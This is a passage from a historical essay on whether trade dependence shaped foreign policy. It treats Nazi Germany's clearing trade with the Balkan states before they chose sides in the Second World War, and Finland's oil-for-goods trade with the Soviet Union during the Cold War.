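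Neal's argument about central banks is more convincing. In the slump, the money circulating in Bulgaria shrank by almost 27 per cent in four years. When a central bank then paid exporters with new money, backed only by marks in Berlin, it increased spending in a depressed economy while foreign loans were hard to get. Neal concluded that clearing gave these governments "the best means available for financing economic recovery". Asenova objects that the new leva also financed German consumption. Both can be true, and the balance changed over time. In 1934 Bulgaria lost little by lending Germany tobacco that was deteriorating in a warehouse. By 1940, when prices were rising and German firms were late with their deliveries, the same credit deprived Bulgarians of goods they could have used. In a report that year, the German economics ministry put the debt to Bulgaria at over 60 million marks,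 or about ten marks for every Bulgarian, and warned that the new banknotes threatened inflation.

### The secret accounts

Germany stopped publishing a full balance of payments after 1935, but its statistical office kept compiling one in secret. The surviving files include separate foreign exchange balances with 35 countries for 1938 to 1940. In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (2001), the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl used them to test the charge of exploitation, which he calls the hypothesis of Hirschman and Child. He defined exploitation as Germany's ability to draw real resources out of a partner through the clearing accounts. If Germany was doing this, its deficit with the partner should have grown steadily as the unpaid balance piled up.

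He found that trade policy alone had a small effect. Steadily growing deficits appeared after German troops had occupied a country, and the exploitation was then massive. *Die deutsche Zahlungsbilanz 1936-1941 und das Problem des Devisenmangels vor Kriegsbeginn*, an earlier article by Ritschl, gives totals that are consistent with this. Germany's total clearing debts to all its partners fell from 433 million marks at the end of 1935 to 244 million two years later, and were 335 million at the end of 1939. They passed 3 billion in 1941 and reached 20 billion in 1944.

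Bulgaria is hard to place in this division between peaceful trade and occupation, because Germany never conquered it. Bulgaria was an ally with German troops on its soil, and it let its clearing surplus grow from 1.8 billion leva in 1939 to 15 billion in 1942. Its cost of living more than doubled between 1939 and 1943.

Ritschl also questioned how far German policy had created the region's dependence, since part of it came from the collapse of southeastern Europe's trade with the Soviet Union. If a country sends 20 per cent of its exports to Germany, 20 per cent to the Soviet Union and 60 per cent elsewhere, and the Soviet trade disappears, Germany's share rises to 25 per cent although it buys nothing more. With the figures adjusted for this, the regional pattern of trade resembled that of 1913, long before the New Plan. Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin, in a 1995 statistical study, likewise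 found that clearing helped to break up world trade but did not redirect much of it towards Germany.

The test's figures begin in 1938, after the years in which the region lent the most to Germany. The test also relies on deficits, which reveal only unpaid deliveries. If Germany had paid half the proper price for Romanian wheat and settled the bill promptly, the accounts would have balanced and the test would have shown no exploitation. Ritschl's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that Germany lived off unpaid Balkan goods before the war, but weaker on whether Germany paid fair prices.

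### Merchants, fairs and institutes

A balance in Berlin was useful to Bulgaria only if Bulgarians could find German goods worth ordering, and private organisations did much of the work of matching balances to goods. In *Imperial Institutions*, Gross (2010) studied the German trade fairs, business associations and research institutes that operated in southeastern Europe from 1920 to 1940. These organisations trained local merchants, lobbied governments, advertised German products and cultivated the commercial elite. Gross continued this work in his book *Export Empire* (2015), whose chapter *Stabilizing the Reichsmark bloc* covers these networks under Hitler.

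Saxon businessmen were especially active, because their region relied on exports more than any other in Germany and the Depression had ruined many of its foreign markets. They and their allies in other cities wanted a continental bloc in which the southeast would supply food and raw materials and buy German machinery. They had begun planning it in the 1920s, before the Nazis took power. In November 1938 one of their leaders, Tilo von Wilmowsky, told a meeting of businessmen from Germany and the Danube countries that an economic union was becoming politically possible. By then the private organisations were losing their independence. They helped drive Jewish merchants out of the Balkan trade and later used their expertise to support the war economy.

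Gross describes what these organisations did as "soft power", the ability to attract rather than force. His account makes it unlikely that Germany simply plundered the region in the 1930s, since Germans spent years trying to make their predominance acceptable to local elites. But the Bulgarian records in Asenova's thesis suggest that money did more than culture to win support. The exporters who pressed for larger German quotas wanted to sell perishable goods that had no other market.

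### Overpayment and influence

Hirschman's argument differs from Child's more than Ritschl's label suggests. Child argued that Germany profited at its partners' expense. In Hirschman's theory, a power's influence grows with what its partner gains from the trade. Evidence that Germany paid above world prices therefore doesn't refute him, since we would expect it to do so if it was buying influence. Ritschl's finding about the Soviet market doesn't refute him either, because Hirschman never thought that a power had to create the dependence it used.

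Proof that Germany had systematically underpaid would have been a bigger problem for the theory, though the unspent marks would still have given Germany some hold over its partners. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argued in 1995 that the balances trapped the small states, because a country that broke off the trade risked losing what Germany still owed it. The managing board of the Bulgarian National Bank, alarmed by the growing pile of blocked marks, recommended finding other export markets without provoking "repressive measures from the German side". In October 1939 the bank signed a new agreement that considerably increased trade with Germany.

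## Did trade decide which Balkan states joined the Axis?

Trade dependence alone does not explain which states in the region joined the Axis. Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece all sold a large part of their exports to Germany, but they did not all take the same side. The Bulgarian bankers who feared German reprisals in 1939 were worried about trade, and their government joined the Axis within a year and a half. Hungary and Romania also joined the Tripartite Pact, the alliance that Germany, Italy and Japan had formed in September 1940. Yugoslavia signed it too, but two days later a group of officers overthrew the government. Greece never signed, and fought first Italy and then Germany.

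### Five countries side by side

The export shares below come from *Der Außenhandel der Länder und ihr Verkehr mit dem Deutschen Reich*, a set of tables in the German statistical yearbook for 1939/40, and count Austria as part of Germany. The figures in brackets also include sales to Czechoslovakia and Poland. Economists in Vienna, working under Nazi rule, calculated them for WIFO's *Deutschlands Handel mit den Südostländern* (1939) after Germany had conquered both countries.

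| State | Exports going to Germany, 1938 (%) | Territory | Military exposure | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 46 (51) | Wanted the land it lost in 1920 | Bordered Germany from March 1938 | Joined the Axis, 20 November 1940 |
| Romania | 27 (37) | Lost about a third of its land in summer 1940 | Soviet Union to the east; France, its protector, fell in June 1940 | Joined, 23 November 1940 |
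| Bulgaria | 59 (69) | Wanted southern Dobruja and an Aegean coast | German army across the Danube by early 1941 | Joined, 1 March 1941 |
| Yugoslavia | 42 (51) | Neighbours wanted its land | Germany, Italy or their allies on most borders by March 1941 | Joined, 25 March 1941; coup on 27 March; Germany invaded on 6 April |
| Greece | 40 (45) | Italy and Bulgaria wanted its land | Italian army in Albania from April 1939 | Fought Italy from 28 October 1940 and Germany from 6 April 1941 |

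The states that joined the Axis and those that fought it sent Germany similar shares of their exports, an average of 44 per cent for Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria and 41 per cent for Yugoslavia and Greece. Romania depended least on the German market, yet it later sent more soldiers against the Soviet Union than any other German ally. Bulgaria depended most, and its share reached 68 per cent in 1939 according to *Der Außenhandel der Länder und ihr Verkehr*, yet it never declared war on the Soviet Union. Turkey sold Germany 44 per cent of its exports in 1938 and signed an alliance with Britain and France the next year, but it then stayed out of the fighting.

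Five cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trade. The order of events is better evidence because it shows what had changed just before each government chose.

### How conquest made countries more dependent

Much of the dependence in the table came from German annexations. In 1938 Hungary sold 27 per cent of its exports to Germany within its old borders and another 18 per cent to Austria, which Germany had annexed that March. Exports to Czechoslovakia and Poland bring the total to 51 per cent. In eighteen months, these annexations nearly doubled the share of Hungarian exports that Berlin could stop.

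The next table uses import figures from *Der Handelsverkehr wichtiger Länder mit dem Deutschen Reich*, another of the German statistical tables, to compare each state's combined purchases from Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia over ten years. The 1939 figures are slightly too low because they leave out Slovakia, which had become a separate state.

| State | Share of imports, 1929 (%) | Share of imports, 1939 (%) |
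|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 55 | 51 |
| Yugoslavia | 51 | 54 |
| Romania | 50 | 56 |
| Bulgaria | 39 | 70 |
| Greece | 14 | 32 |

Before the Depression, Hungary, Yugoslavia and Romania already bought about half their imports from Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia. In 1929, a country that quarreled with one of these three governments could still buy from the other two. By 1939, Germany alone could stop nearly all of that trade. In Hirschman's terms, Germany gained influence over the three importers mainly by taking Vienna and Prague, so their dependence on Germany followed its military expansion.

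In Bulgaria and Greece, by contrast, German trade grew at the expense of other suppliers, but the two ended up on opposite sides of the war.

### The Romanian treaty and the British guarantee

On 16 March 1939, the day after German troops entered Prague, the Romanian minister in London called on Sir Orme Sargent at the Foreign Office. According to Sargent's minutes, reproduced in CIA's *Excerpts from the British Foreign Office Documents*, the minister warned that Germany would make Hungary a vassal within months and then break up Romania as it had broken up Czechoslovakia. The next day he spoke of something close to a German ultimatum, which his government denied.

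Germany and Romania had been negotiating over trade since February, and they signed a treaty on 23 March. According to *Trade Treaty*, a newspaper report, it would run until March 1944 and set up a multi-year economic plan that took account of Germany's import needs, with trade between the two countries kept in balance. The Manawatu Standard's *Treaty Signed* (1939) described free zones along the Danube where Germany would dominate industry and shipping, and a joint company to study Romania's oil deposits.

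Romania had just seen neighbouring Czechoslovakia destroyed, so it had reason to sign the German treaty whether or not it wanted the trade. But it did not treat the treaty as a choice of sides. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1939), a legal journal's record of new treaties, quotes Romania's offer to sign similar agreements with any other country that wished to. It also reports that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons on 27 March that Romania had assured him the treaty contained no political clause. Within days France agreed to double its purchases of Romanian petrol and lower its duties on Romanian produce, according to *New Commercial Agreement*. UK Parliament's *Protocol between the Government of the United Kingdom and the Roumanian Government* (1939) lists the economic agreement that Britain signed with Romania on 11 May. Romania was hedging, and the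 German treaty had made the Western powers readier to trade with it.

On 13 April 1939, after Italy had invaded Albania, Britain and France promised to help Romania and Greece if anyone threatened their independence. Romania accepted the promise three weeks after signing its economic treaty with Germany. The promise was plainly aimed at Germany, so the treaty had probably not secured Romania's alignment.

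Britain's guarantee to Romania was weaker than it looked. *Anglo‑Romanian Relations and the Soviet Union, 1939‑40* argues that Britain meant it as a public statement against changing borders by force, not against every change of border. A settlement that Romania signed under pressure might not count as a breach. The article also argues that the guarantee undermined British attempts to provoke Romanian resistance in 1940.

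When war came in September 1939, all five states stayed neutral. This suited Germany, which wanted the region's oil and grain and did not need its armies. Trade dependence predicts neutrality, but so does fear of the German army, which was then destroying Poland, and we cannot tell from the outcome which mattered more. Both had limits, since Hungary sent half its exports to Germany and German-controlled lands but still refused to let German troops use its railways to attack Poland.

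### Romania loses its protector

Romania's position collapsed in the ten weeks after the German breakthrough in France. At the end of May 1940, as the British army was leaving through Dunkirk, Romania agreed to exchange oil for German arms. On 26 June, four days after France signed its armistice, the Soviet Union demanded Bessarabia and northern Bukovina. Germany, which had conceded Bessarabia to Moscow in a secret protocol the previous August, advised Romania to yield, and Romania did so within two days. On 1 July it renounced the British guarantee, and the next day King Carol II asked Hitler for a German military mission.

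Hitler replied that Romania must first settle with Hungary and Bulgaria, which both claimed Romanian territory. Direct talks with Hungary failed, and Hitler did not want a war near the oil wells, so on 30 August the German and Italian foreign ministers imposed the Second Vienna Award. It gave Hungary northern Transylvania, about 43,000 square kilometres. A week later, in the Treaty of Craiova, Romania handed southern Dobruja to Bulgaria. Carol abdicated and General Ion Antonescu took power. Germany and Italy had guaranteed Romania's remaining territory. German troops arrived in October, and Romania joined the pact in November.

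Historians disagree about how willingly Romania sided with Germany. Haynes's *Romanian Policy Towards Germany, 1936-40* (2000) rejects the view that Romania stayed pro-Western until Western neglect and German pressure forced it to change sides. She argues that Romanian politicians drew Germany into political and economic cooperation, and that Germany, their protector, then let them down. The historian Dennis Deletant praised Haynes and found it convincing that King Carol and his ministers were responding to a shifting balance of power. LSE's *British Clandestine Activities in Romania* (2016) reviews his own later book, in which he argues that Romania had always inclined towards the Allies because they had supported its enlargement in 1918.

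The two views are compatible if the government liked one side and expected the other to win. Either way, the decisive change of policy came when France fell. By WIFO's figures, Germany and the countries it later took received 38 per cent of Romanian exports in the first half of 1938 and 37 per cent a year later, so trade with Germany was much the same before and after the treaty. Romania therefore comes close to meeting the earlier test for fear as the cause.

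The inequality *B* > *A* + *pT* leads to the same conclusion. In 1939, the extra security Romania could gain from joining the coalition against Germany (*B*) was large enough to be at least worth discussing. By July 1940, *B* was close to zero because Britain had no army on the continent that could reach Romania. When *B* is zero, a government will not join even if Germany has no trade to cut off.

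Territory then tied Romania to Germany more firmly than oil contracts had. Reviews in History, reviewing another Deletant book, reports that the attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 was popular in Romania because most people saw it as a holy war to regain Bessarabia and northern Bukovina.

### Land for Hungary, and for Bulgaria

Hungary gained territory through Germany before allying with it. In November 1938 the First Vienna Award gave Hungary a strip of southern Slovakia, and in March 1939 it took Ruthenia while Germany occupied Prague. It received Northern Transylvania in 1940 and less than three months later became the first of the five to sign the pact. This pattern fits Schweller's argument about territorial claims. The reward also kept Hungary obedient, because Romania wanted Transylvania back and only Germany could settle the matter. Hungary signed a treaty of friendship with Yugoslavia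 in December 1940, but the following April it joined the German attack on that country and took territory from it. Hungary's prime minister, Pál Teleki, shot himself that month.

Bulgaria would have joined first if trade had decided the matter, but King Boris III avoided a commitment throughout the autumn of 1940. He declined Mussolini's invitation to attack Greece, and when Hitler asked him in November to sign the Tripartite Pact, he asked for time. Later that month, Bulgaria also refused a Soviet offer of a mutual assistance treaty and support for its claims to land in Thrace.

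Land alone does not easily explain Bulgaria's choice, because Germany and the Soviet Union were offering it much the same coast. Boris also feared that a Soviet alliance would end his monarchy, after watching Moscow absorb the Baltic states in the summer of 1940. The German army's position then changed over the winter. Italy's invasion of Greece had gone badly, Hitler had decided to rescue it, and his divisions in Romania needed to cross Bulgaria. If Bulgaria had refused, it would have had to fight them. The prime minister, Bogdan Filov, signed the Tripartite Pact in Vienna on 1 March 1941 as German troops were about to enter the country, and Germany promised Bulgaria the Aegean coast of Thrace.

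Trade cannot explain why Bulgaria joined the Axis in March 1941 rather than November 1940. It could help explain why no Bulgarian government of these years seriously proposed joining Britain, which had bought less than 5 per cent of the country's exports in 1938. But Britain also could not have given Bulgaria the territory it wanted, because most of it belonged to Greece, whose independence Britain had guaranteed.

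### Yugoslavia signs, and its officers revolt

Until 25 March 1941, Yugoslavia is the best case for trade influence, but after that date it is one of the worst. WIFO (1939) attributed 89 per cent of the growth in Yugoslav exports between 1932 and 1938 to Germany, which paid well above world prices for Yugoslav wheat and so shielded the country from the fall in world markets that began in 1937. A government influenced by its trade should have wanted to protect that market.

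Yugoslavia's regent, Prince Paul, sympathized with Britain but gave way to German pressure after Bulgaria signed the Tripartite Pact. His war minister told the crown council that the Germans would quickly take Belgrade, Zagreb and Ljubljana, and that the army could hold out in the mountains for perhaps six weeks. Britain could offer little help. The government bargained for good terms, and Germany promised to respect Yugoslavia's borders, not to ask for the passage of troops, and to consider Yugoslavia's interest in the Greek port of Salonika. Ministers signed the pact in Vienna on 25 March. As far as we know, their deliberations concerned invasion and national unity far more than the loss of export markets.

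In the early hours of 27 March, air force and army officers, most of them Serbs, seized power and ended the regency. Crowds in Belgrade chanted that war was better than the pact. British agents had encouraged the plotters, but many Serb officers also remembered the First World War, when Serbia had fought beside Britain and France, and resented the regency's concessions to the Croats. If Hirschman's commercial fifth column existed in Yugoslavia, it was among landowners and mine managers, not the officers, whose incomes did not depend on exports of wheat or copper.

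After the coup, the new government did not repudiate the pact and assured Berlin that it would keep to the country's treaties. Hitler nevertheless decided on the day of the coup to destroy Yugoslavia. Germany and its allies attacked on 6 April, and the army surrendered on 17 April. The officers had misjudged either the risk or how much time they had. Still, the prospect of losing trade with Germany, the country's largest customer, did not stop them from overthrowing the government that had signed the pact.

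### Greece accepts the cost

According to WIFO's *Die Entwicklungstendenzen des Außenhandels in Südosteuropa* (1940), Greece and Turkey tried to trade less with Germany and more with Britain and France when war broke out. Greece lost trade as a result. Between September and December 1939, its exports were 19 per cent lower than in the same months of 1938, and its imports were 32 per cent lower. The British and French share of Greek exports roughly doubled and the American share rose from 19 to 32 per cent, but sales to these countries did not make up for lost sales elsewhere. By the spring of 1940 Greece was increasing its trade with Germany again.

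Greece still went to war that autumn, after its dictator, Ioannis Metaxas, rejected an Italian ultimatum on 28 October 1940. The Greek army drove the invaders back into Albania. Greece was resisting Italy, which bought far less from it than Germany did, so this first decision is weak evidence of how much leverage Germany had. Metaxas took care not to provoke Germany, and in January 1941 he turned down a British offer of troops because he thought they were too few to help but enough to bring on a German attack.

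The stronger evidence comes after his death at the end of that month. His successor accepted a British force, which began landing in March, when German divisions were visibly moving south through Bulgaria. By then the government had to choose between resisting and submitting to an occupation that Italy would share. A customer that threatens to occupy a country can't use its purchases to reward neutrality, because the country would lose its independence either way.

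Greece also depended on Britain, because it imported a large part of its grain by sea and the British navy controlled the sea. A Greek government that sided with Germany would have had to feed its cities without that grain. Although Greece's trade with Germany was larger, the trade that Britain could stop was harder to do without.

### What trade could have contributed

The better argument for trade is that it removed alternatives years before the crises. *Economic Diplomacy and the Origins of the Second World War* (Kaiser 1981) describes how German trade with eastern Europe grew in the 1930s and how Britain and France failed to respond. *Danubian States* (Butlin, May 1939) reports the economist S. J. Butlin's view that the Danube countries were vulnerable because they were short of land and had low living standards. He thought they had to have export markets, which Germany would provide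 "at a price".

By the first months of the war, the region had few alternatives to trade with Germany. From September 1939 Britain and France together bought only 5.0 per cent of Hungary's exports, 6.3 per cent of Yugoslavia's and 1.5 per cent of Bulgaria's, by WIFO's figures. In 1938 the region had imported 2.12 million tonnes of coal and coke, 86 per cent of it from Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland and less than 10 per cent from Britain and France. A government that broke with Germany in 1940 would have had to find new suppliers of coal for its industry as well as new buyers for its harvest.

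WIFO had an interest in presenting trade with Germany as natural, but the small Western purchases are consistent with Kaiser's account of British and French inaction. They also weaken the claim that Germany closed off the alternatives, because Britain and France had never bought much from these countries. Romania had the most Western trade of the three states that joined the Axis. Its sales to Britain and France held up through the first months of the war, but it still sided with Germany as soon as France was defeated.

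Trade probably had the most influence in 1939, when it made neutrality easy and profitable for governments that were already afraid. It probably mattered least from the summer of 1940, when Germany offered land or border guarantees, or had an army at the frontier, and a threat to stop buying tobacco would have added little. The German documents might still contain private threats of this kind, but they would need to have been very effective to explain why Romania signed the Tripartite Pact four months before Yugoslavia, which depended more on trade with Germany (42 per cent against 27).

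Geography also makes it hard to separate the two explanations. WIFO's economists credited the railways and the Danube with making German trade with the southeast secure in wartime. German divisions moved along the same routes in 1940 and 1941, while Britain could reach only Greece, by sea. Even if Hungary had sold its whole wheat crop in London, it would still have had the German army on its border.

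## Did trade with the Soviet Union constrain Finland's foreign policy?

Finland's position in the Cold War was much like Hungary's in 1940, because its largest trading partner in the east was also the power most likely to invade it. Finland bought most of its oil from the Soviet Union and paid with ships and machinery, and for forty years its governments took care not to offend Moscow. The evidence on whether trade caused this caution is better than for the Balkans, because the trade collapsed within months in 1990 and 1991 while the border stayed the same, and because historians can now read much of what Finnish officials wrote to one another about the trade.

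### A word that Finns resent

"Finlandization" means that a small country avoids opposing a powerful neighbour's foreign policy but keeps its formal independence and political system. West Germans such as the political scientist Richard Löwenthal made the word known in the late 1960s, when they feared what would happen to their country if American troops left. The Bavarian conservative Franz Josef Strauss and his allies then used it to attack Chancellor Willy Brandt's attempts to normalise relations with East Germany. In both cases, Finland was a cautionary example in a debate about West Germany.

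Many Finns hear "finlandization" as a charge of cowardice against people who kept a parliamentary democracy alive next to the Soviet Union. When a minister, Ville Niinistö, accused the government of finlandization in 2014 over its energy ties with Russia, people argued more about the insult than about energy, the historian Matala (2023) writes in *National Security, Security of Supply*. She uses the word to describe how Finnish governments adapted to Soviet security interests and how Finns learned to censor themselves.

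### From reparations to clearing

Before the war the Soviet Union accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of Finland's foreign trade. Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939–40 and again from 1941, alongside Germany, and the armistice of September 1944 obliged it to deliver 300 million dollars' worth of goods as reparations. The metal and engineering industries supplied more than 60 per cent of these goods, though their products had made up 4 per cent of Finland's exports before the war. Finland had to expand its shipyards and machine works to meet the demand, and when the deliveries ended in 1952 those factories needed a customer. Hirschman had advised a power-seeking government to encourage its trading partner to export goods that the partner could not easily sell elsewhere, and the reparations had a similar effect.

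Finland's foreign policy was already cautious before its first five-year trade agreement with the Soviet Union, which covered 1951 to 1955 (Hemmilä 1983, *Realization of Finnish-Soviet Five-Year Trade Agreements and Variations in Trade*). Finland declined Marshall Plan aid in 1947 because Moscow opposed the plan. In the Agreement of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance of April 1948, it promised to resist any attack by Germany or Germany's allies on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland, with Soviet help if necessary. Finnish leaders feared that Moscow would one day invoke this treaty to demand military consultations and then send troops. The later trade may have reinforced this caution, but it cannot have started it.

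The five-year agreements fixed the volume and composition of trade, and yearly protocols listed the goods. The two countries settled payments by clearing, through paired accounts of the kind Germany had used with Bulgaria. Finland wanted few Soviet goods in large quantities except fuel, so the value of the oil it bought limited the value of the ships and machines it could sell.

*Finland Foreign Trade* puts the Soviet share of Finland's trade at over 30 per cent just after the war. The share fell for two decades, then rose after 1973, when higher oil prices raised the limit on Finnish exports to the Soviet Union. *Finnish trade with the USSR*, by the Bank of Finland economist Pekka Sutela (2005), puts the peak at more than a quarter of exports in the early to mid 1980s and the average from 1952 to 1990 at about 15 per cent.

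To replace its Soviet buyers, Finland would have had to raise its other sales by 18 per cent in an average year and by a third or slightly more at the peak, far less than Bulgaria would have needed to replace its German buyers. Even at the peak, Finland depended on the Soviet Union only about as much as Romania depended on Germany in 1938. But these figures don't show how concentrated the trade was. Soviet orders mattered most to shipbuilding and metalworking, and the Soviet Union supplied up to three quarters of Finland's crude oil.

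Juho Kusti Paasikivi, president from 1946 to 1956, reportedly thought that too large a Soviet share of Finland's trade would threaten its sovereignty, though accounts put his limit anywhere from 12 to 25 per cent. *The Folklore of Finland's Eastern Trade* (Sutela 2007), a study of memoirs and novels about the trade, retells a Soviet diplomat's story from 1977. In the story, Paasikivi's successor, Urho Kekkonen, joked in talks with the Soviet premier that the old man must be turning in his grave, but that Paasikivi had been a pessimist and he himself was an optimist.

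### The night frost of 1958–59

In August 1958 the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a coalition with 137 of the 200 seats in parliament. The coalition excluded the communist-led People's Democratic League, which had done well in the election, and included two Social Democrats whom Moscow distrusted. The Soviet government first applied economic pressure by holding up trade negotiations, suspending talks about the Saimaa Canal and interrupting oil deliveries. In October its ambassador left Helsinki, and Moscow did not replace him. President Kekkonen's party, the Agrarian League, withdrew its ministers, and Fagerholm announced his resignation on 4 December. An Agrarian minority government took over in January 1959. Kekkonen then met Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in Leningrad, and relations recovered. The state oil company, Neste, was ordered to buy more Soviet oil.

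This was the clearest case of economic coercion in any crisis between the two countries, and it worked in little more than three months. A former head of the KGB's Helsinki station later wrote that Moscow had never put economic pressure on Finland, but then described how it had used both pressure and inducements to remove the Finnish government then in office.

Finnish ministers seem to have feared more than the loss of trade. In November the American senator Hubert Humphrey offered Finland economic support, which would have reduced the cost of defying Moscow (the *T* in the earlier inequality). The foreign ministry declined because it thought American help would do more harm than good. A government worried mainly about lost orders would have had reason to accept, although even with American money Finland might not have found new buyers for its ships quickly.

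Kekkonen also gained from Fagerholm's fall. He had warned against the cabinet from the start, and for the next twenty years no party could enter government without his consent. Historians still dispute his motives. The concession concerned who sat in the cabinet, and since Fagerholm's government had no plan to join NATO, its fall did very little harm to the Western alliance.

### The note of 1961

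On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union sent Finland a diplomatic note that cited West German rearmament and proposed military consultations under the 1948 treaty, a demand Finnish leaders had feared since 1948. President Kekkonen travelled to Novosibirsk in November, and Khrushchev agreed to postpone the consultations. During the crisis Olavi Honka, the candidate of a broad alliance against Kekkonen, withdrew from the coming presidential election. Kekkonen won easily early the next year, and some Finns have suspected ever since that he had a hand in the note, though nobody has proved it.

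Trade explains little here. Moscow put pressure on Finland through the treaty and the army behind it, and did not need to stop any oil. Finland had also moved closer to the West commercially earlier in 1961 by becoming associated with the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), and it gave Soviet goods the same tariff cuts. If the Soviet leaders had relied mainly on commerce to hold Finland, the EFTA association should have worried them more than it did.

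### Two agreements and an agency

Finland used a similar method with the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. Britain's entry in 1973 would have left Finnish paper exporters facing tariffs in one of their main markets, so the government negotiated a free trade agreement with the EEC. It signed the agreement only in October 1973, five months after a cooperation agreement with Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. The Comecon agreement set up a joint commission and changed little in practice, but it let Finland present the two agreements as balanced. Sutela notes that parliament declared it would scrap the EEC agreement if Soviet trade suffered.

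Kekkonen's supporters argued that Moscow would tolerate Finland's free trade agreement with the European Economic Community only while he remained in office. In January 1973 parliament passed an emergency law that extended his term by four years without an election. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Soviet pressure and how much to Kekkonen's use of that pressure. Finland still gained access to the Western market, and if trade with the Soviet Union had simply determined its policy, it would have had no reason or opportunity to bargain in this way.

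Finland's decision in 1974 not to join the International Energy Agency (IEA) is better evidence that trade did constrain its foreign policy. Western oil-importing countries founded the IEA after the Arab oil embargo, and its members would share oil in an emergency. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland joined, though they were also neutral. Matala found the Finnish trade ministry's memorandum, which had seven and a half pages in favour of joining. Finland stayed out because of one sentence, which warned that it might conceivably have to hand Soviet oil to other members if a majority drawn largely from NATO so decided.

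The files contain no Soviet demand that Finland stay out, and no sign that Finnish officials ever asked for Moscow's view. The closest thing to a demand is a December 1974 article in the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which attacked the agency without mentioning Finland. Officials in Helsinki sent a summary of it to the president and the prime minister, and the government dropped its hopes of partial membership. Finnish officials had learned to anticipate Soviet objections and to refer to them indirectly, usually as the country's "special circumstances".

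Iceland helps to separate the effect of dependence on Soviet oil from that of the Soviet military threat. Like Finland, Iceland bought most of its oil from the Soviet Union and stayed out of the International Energy Agency in 1974, but it had no Soviet border or treaty and had belonged to NATO since 1949. Dependence on Soviet oil may have been enough to keep a country out of an oil-sharing scheme, but it did not keep Iceland out of NATO. This evidence is limited, however, because Iceland is a single small island and France also stayed out of the agency, for reasons related to its Arab suppliers.

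### Oil for guaranteed orders

Trade with the Soviet Union was popular in Finland, and Finns did much of the pushing for it. Industrial managers dominated the Finnish side of the commission that negotiated with Moscow. Ahti Karjalainen, a foreign minister under Kekkonen, recalled that most proposals for large joint projects in the 1960s came from Finns, who had to find something to import to keep exporting. *Manoeuvring into the Soviet market* (Matala, Kansikas and Oiva) describes how shipbuilders lobbied for their contracts. Shipyard workers also benefited from the trade, and the Finnish Communist Party wanted their jobs to last as much as the employers did.

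Finland often paid more than the market price for Soviet oil. In 1972 Neste's director, Uolevi Raade, told Kekkonen that Soviet crude cost 22.30 dollars a ton delivered, when the market price averaged about 20.95. In October 1974 the company paid 92.30 dollars a ton against a market price of 83.70, a premium of 10 per cent. Raade worried that the public might find out. Prime Minister Kalevi Sorsa compared the premium to war reparations.

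Finnish exporters recovered some of this, and one of them later boasted that they "did sell them a lot of air—at a high price". Whether the country gained overall depends on export prices that researchers have not fully worked out, but the gains and losses certainly fell on different people. In 1974–75 a group of forestry companies, which sold mainly to the West, set up a firm to import cheaper oil. The authorities refused it a licence because its purchases would disturb Soviet trade. In this case a domestic constituency did shape policy, but on oil imports rather than foreign affairs.

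Dependence also gave Finland something to bargain with. Kekkonen warned the Soviet statesman Nikolai Podgorny in 1974 that bad publicity about prices could harm the oil trade, and Podgorny agreed that "friendly Finland" should not pay more than others. Finland also hedged against its dependence, which a country wholly under Soviet control could hardly have done. It kept a fleet of ice-strengthened tankers and, by 1984, held commercial oil stocks for more than 130 days. It bought its first nuclear power plant from the Soviet Union and its second from Sweden. As a rough rule, a third of its military equipment came from the Soviet Union, a third from the West and a third from its own factories.

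### After the trade collapsed

By the late 1980s oil was cheap and Soviet deliveries were unreliable, so the value of the oil no longer covered the goods Finland wanted to sell. Moscow ended clearing in December 1990. Export industry spokesmen had fought to keep it for at least two or three more years, and the Finnish state took up their request, as Sutela (2006) describes in a later version of *Finnish Trade with the USSR*. Exports to the Soviet Union fell from 2.4 to 0.8 per cent of national income that winter, according to Gulan's Bank of Finland article *Can large trade shocks cause crises?*

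The collapse of Soviet trade gives a rough idea of how much an embargo might have hurt Finland. Sutela estimates that it caused 2 to 3 percentage points of the 6.2 percent fall in national output in 1991 and eliminated perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 jobs. Economists disagree about its part in the depression that lasted until 1993. Gorodnichenko, Mendoza and Tesar (2012) gave it the central role, while Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen (2021) found that it did serious damage but could not have caused a full crisis without domestic shocks. An embargo in the early 1980s, when the trade peaked, would presumably have hurt more.

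Finland then turned west quickly. It told the IEA in February 1991 that it intended to apply, and joined in 1992. It applied to the European Community in March 1992 and entered the European Union in 1995. Release from trade dependence may explain this turn, but the Soviet Union also broke up in December 1991, and a new treaty with Russia replaced the 1948 one in January 1992. Finland approached the IEA while the Soviet Union and the 1948 treaty still existed, so the failing oil trade probably did matter there, along with the Gulf War and France's decision to join. Finland applied to the Community only after the Soviet Union and the treaty were gone, so that application is weaker evidence that trade had constrained its policy.

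Finnish officials also became less cautious in the 1980s as dependence on Soviet trade rose. In 1982, when the Soviet share of Finland's exports was at its highest, they reopened the question of joining the International Energy Agency (IEA), and some had begun to call Finland's absence from it unnatural. If trade had been the main constraint, they should have been most cautious then.

Finland's absence from NATO is the hardest part of its foreign policy to explain by trade, because it lasted more than thirty years after the clearing trade ended. Russia became one of Finland's largest trading partners again after 2000, although Simola (2008), in *Trade with Russia and its importance for Finnish companies*, judged exports to Russia far less important than in Soviet times. Finland applied to NATO on 18 May 2022, less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and joined in April 2023. European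 sanctions were already cutting its trade with Russia by then, so joining put less trade at risk than it would have a year earlier. But the invasion had also changed Finnish opinion about the danger from Russia, NATO was willing to admit Finland, and much of the Russian army was fighting in Ukraine.

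## How does trade create support for a foreign power inside a country?

Trade could affect which side a country takes by changing its domestic politics. People who would lose from a break in trade may lobby against it, leaders may come to see the national interest differently, or the foreign power may buy politicians and newspapers. In Finland, domestic supporters of trade with the Soviet Union influenced who could import oil, but not which side the country took.

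### Telling lobbying from conviction and bribery

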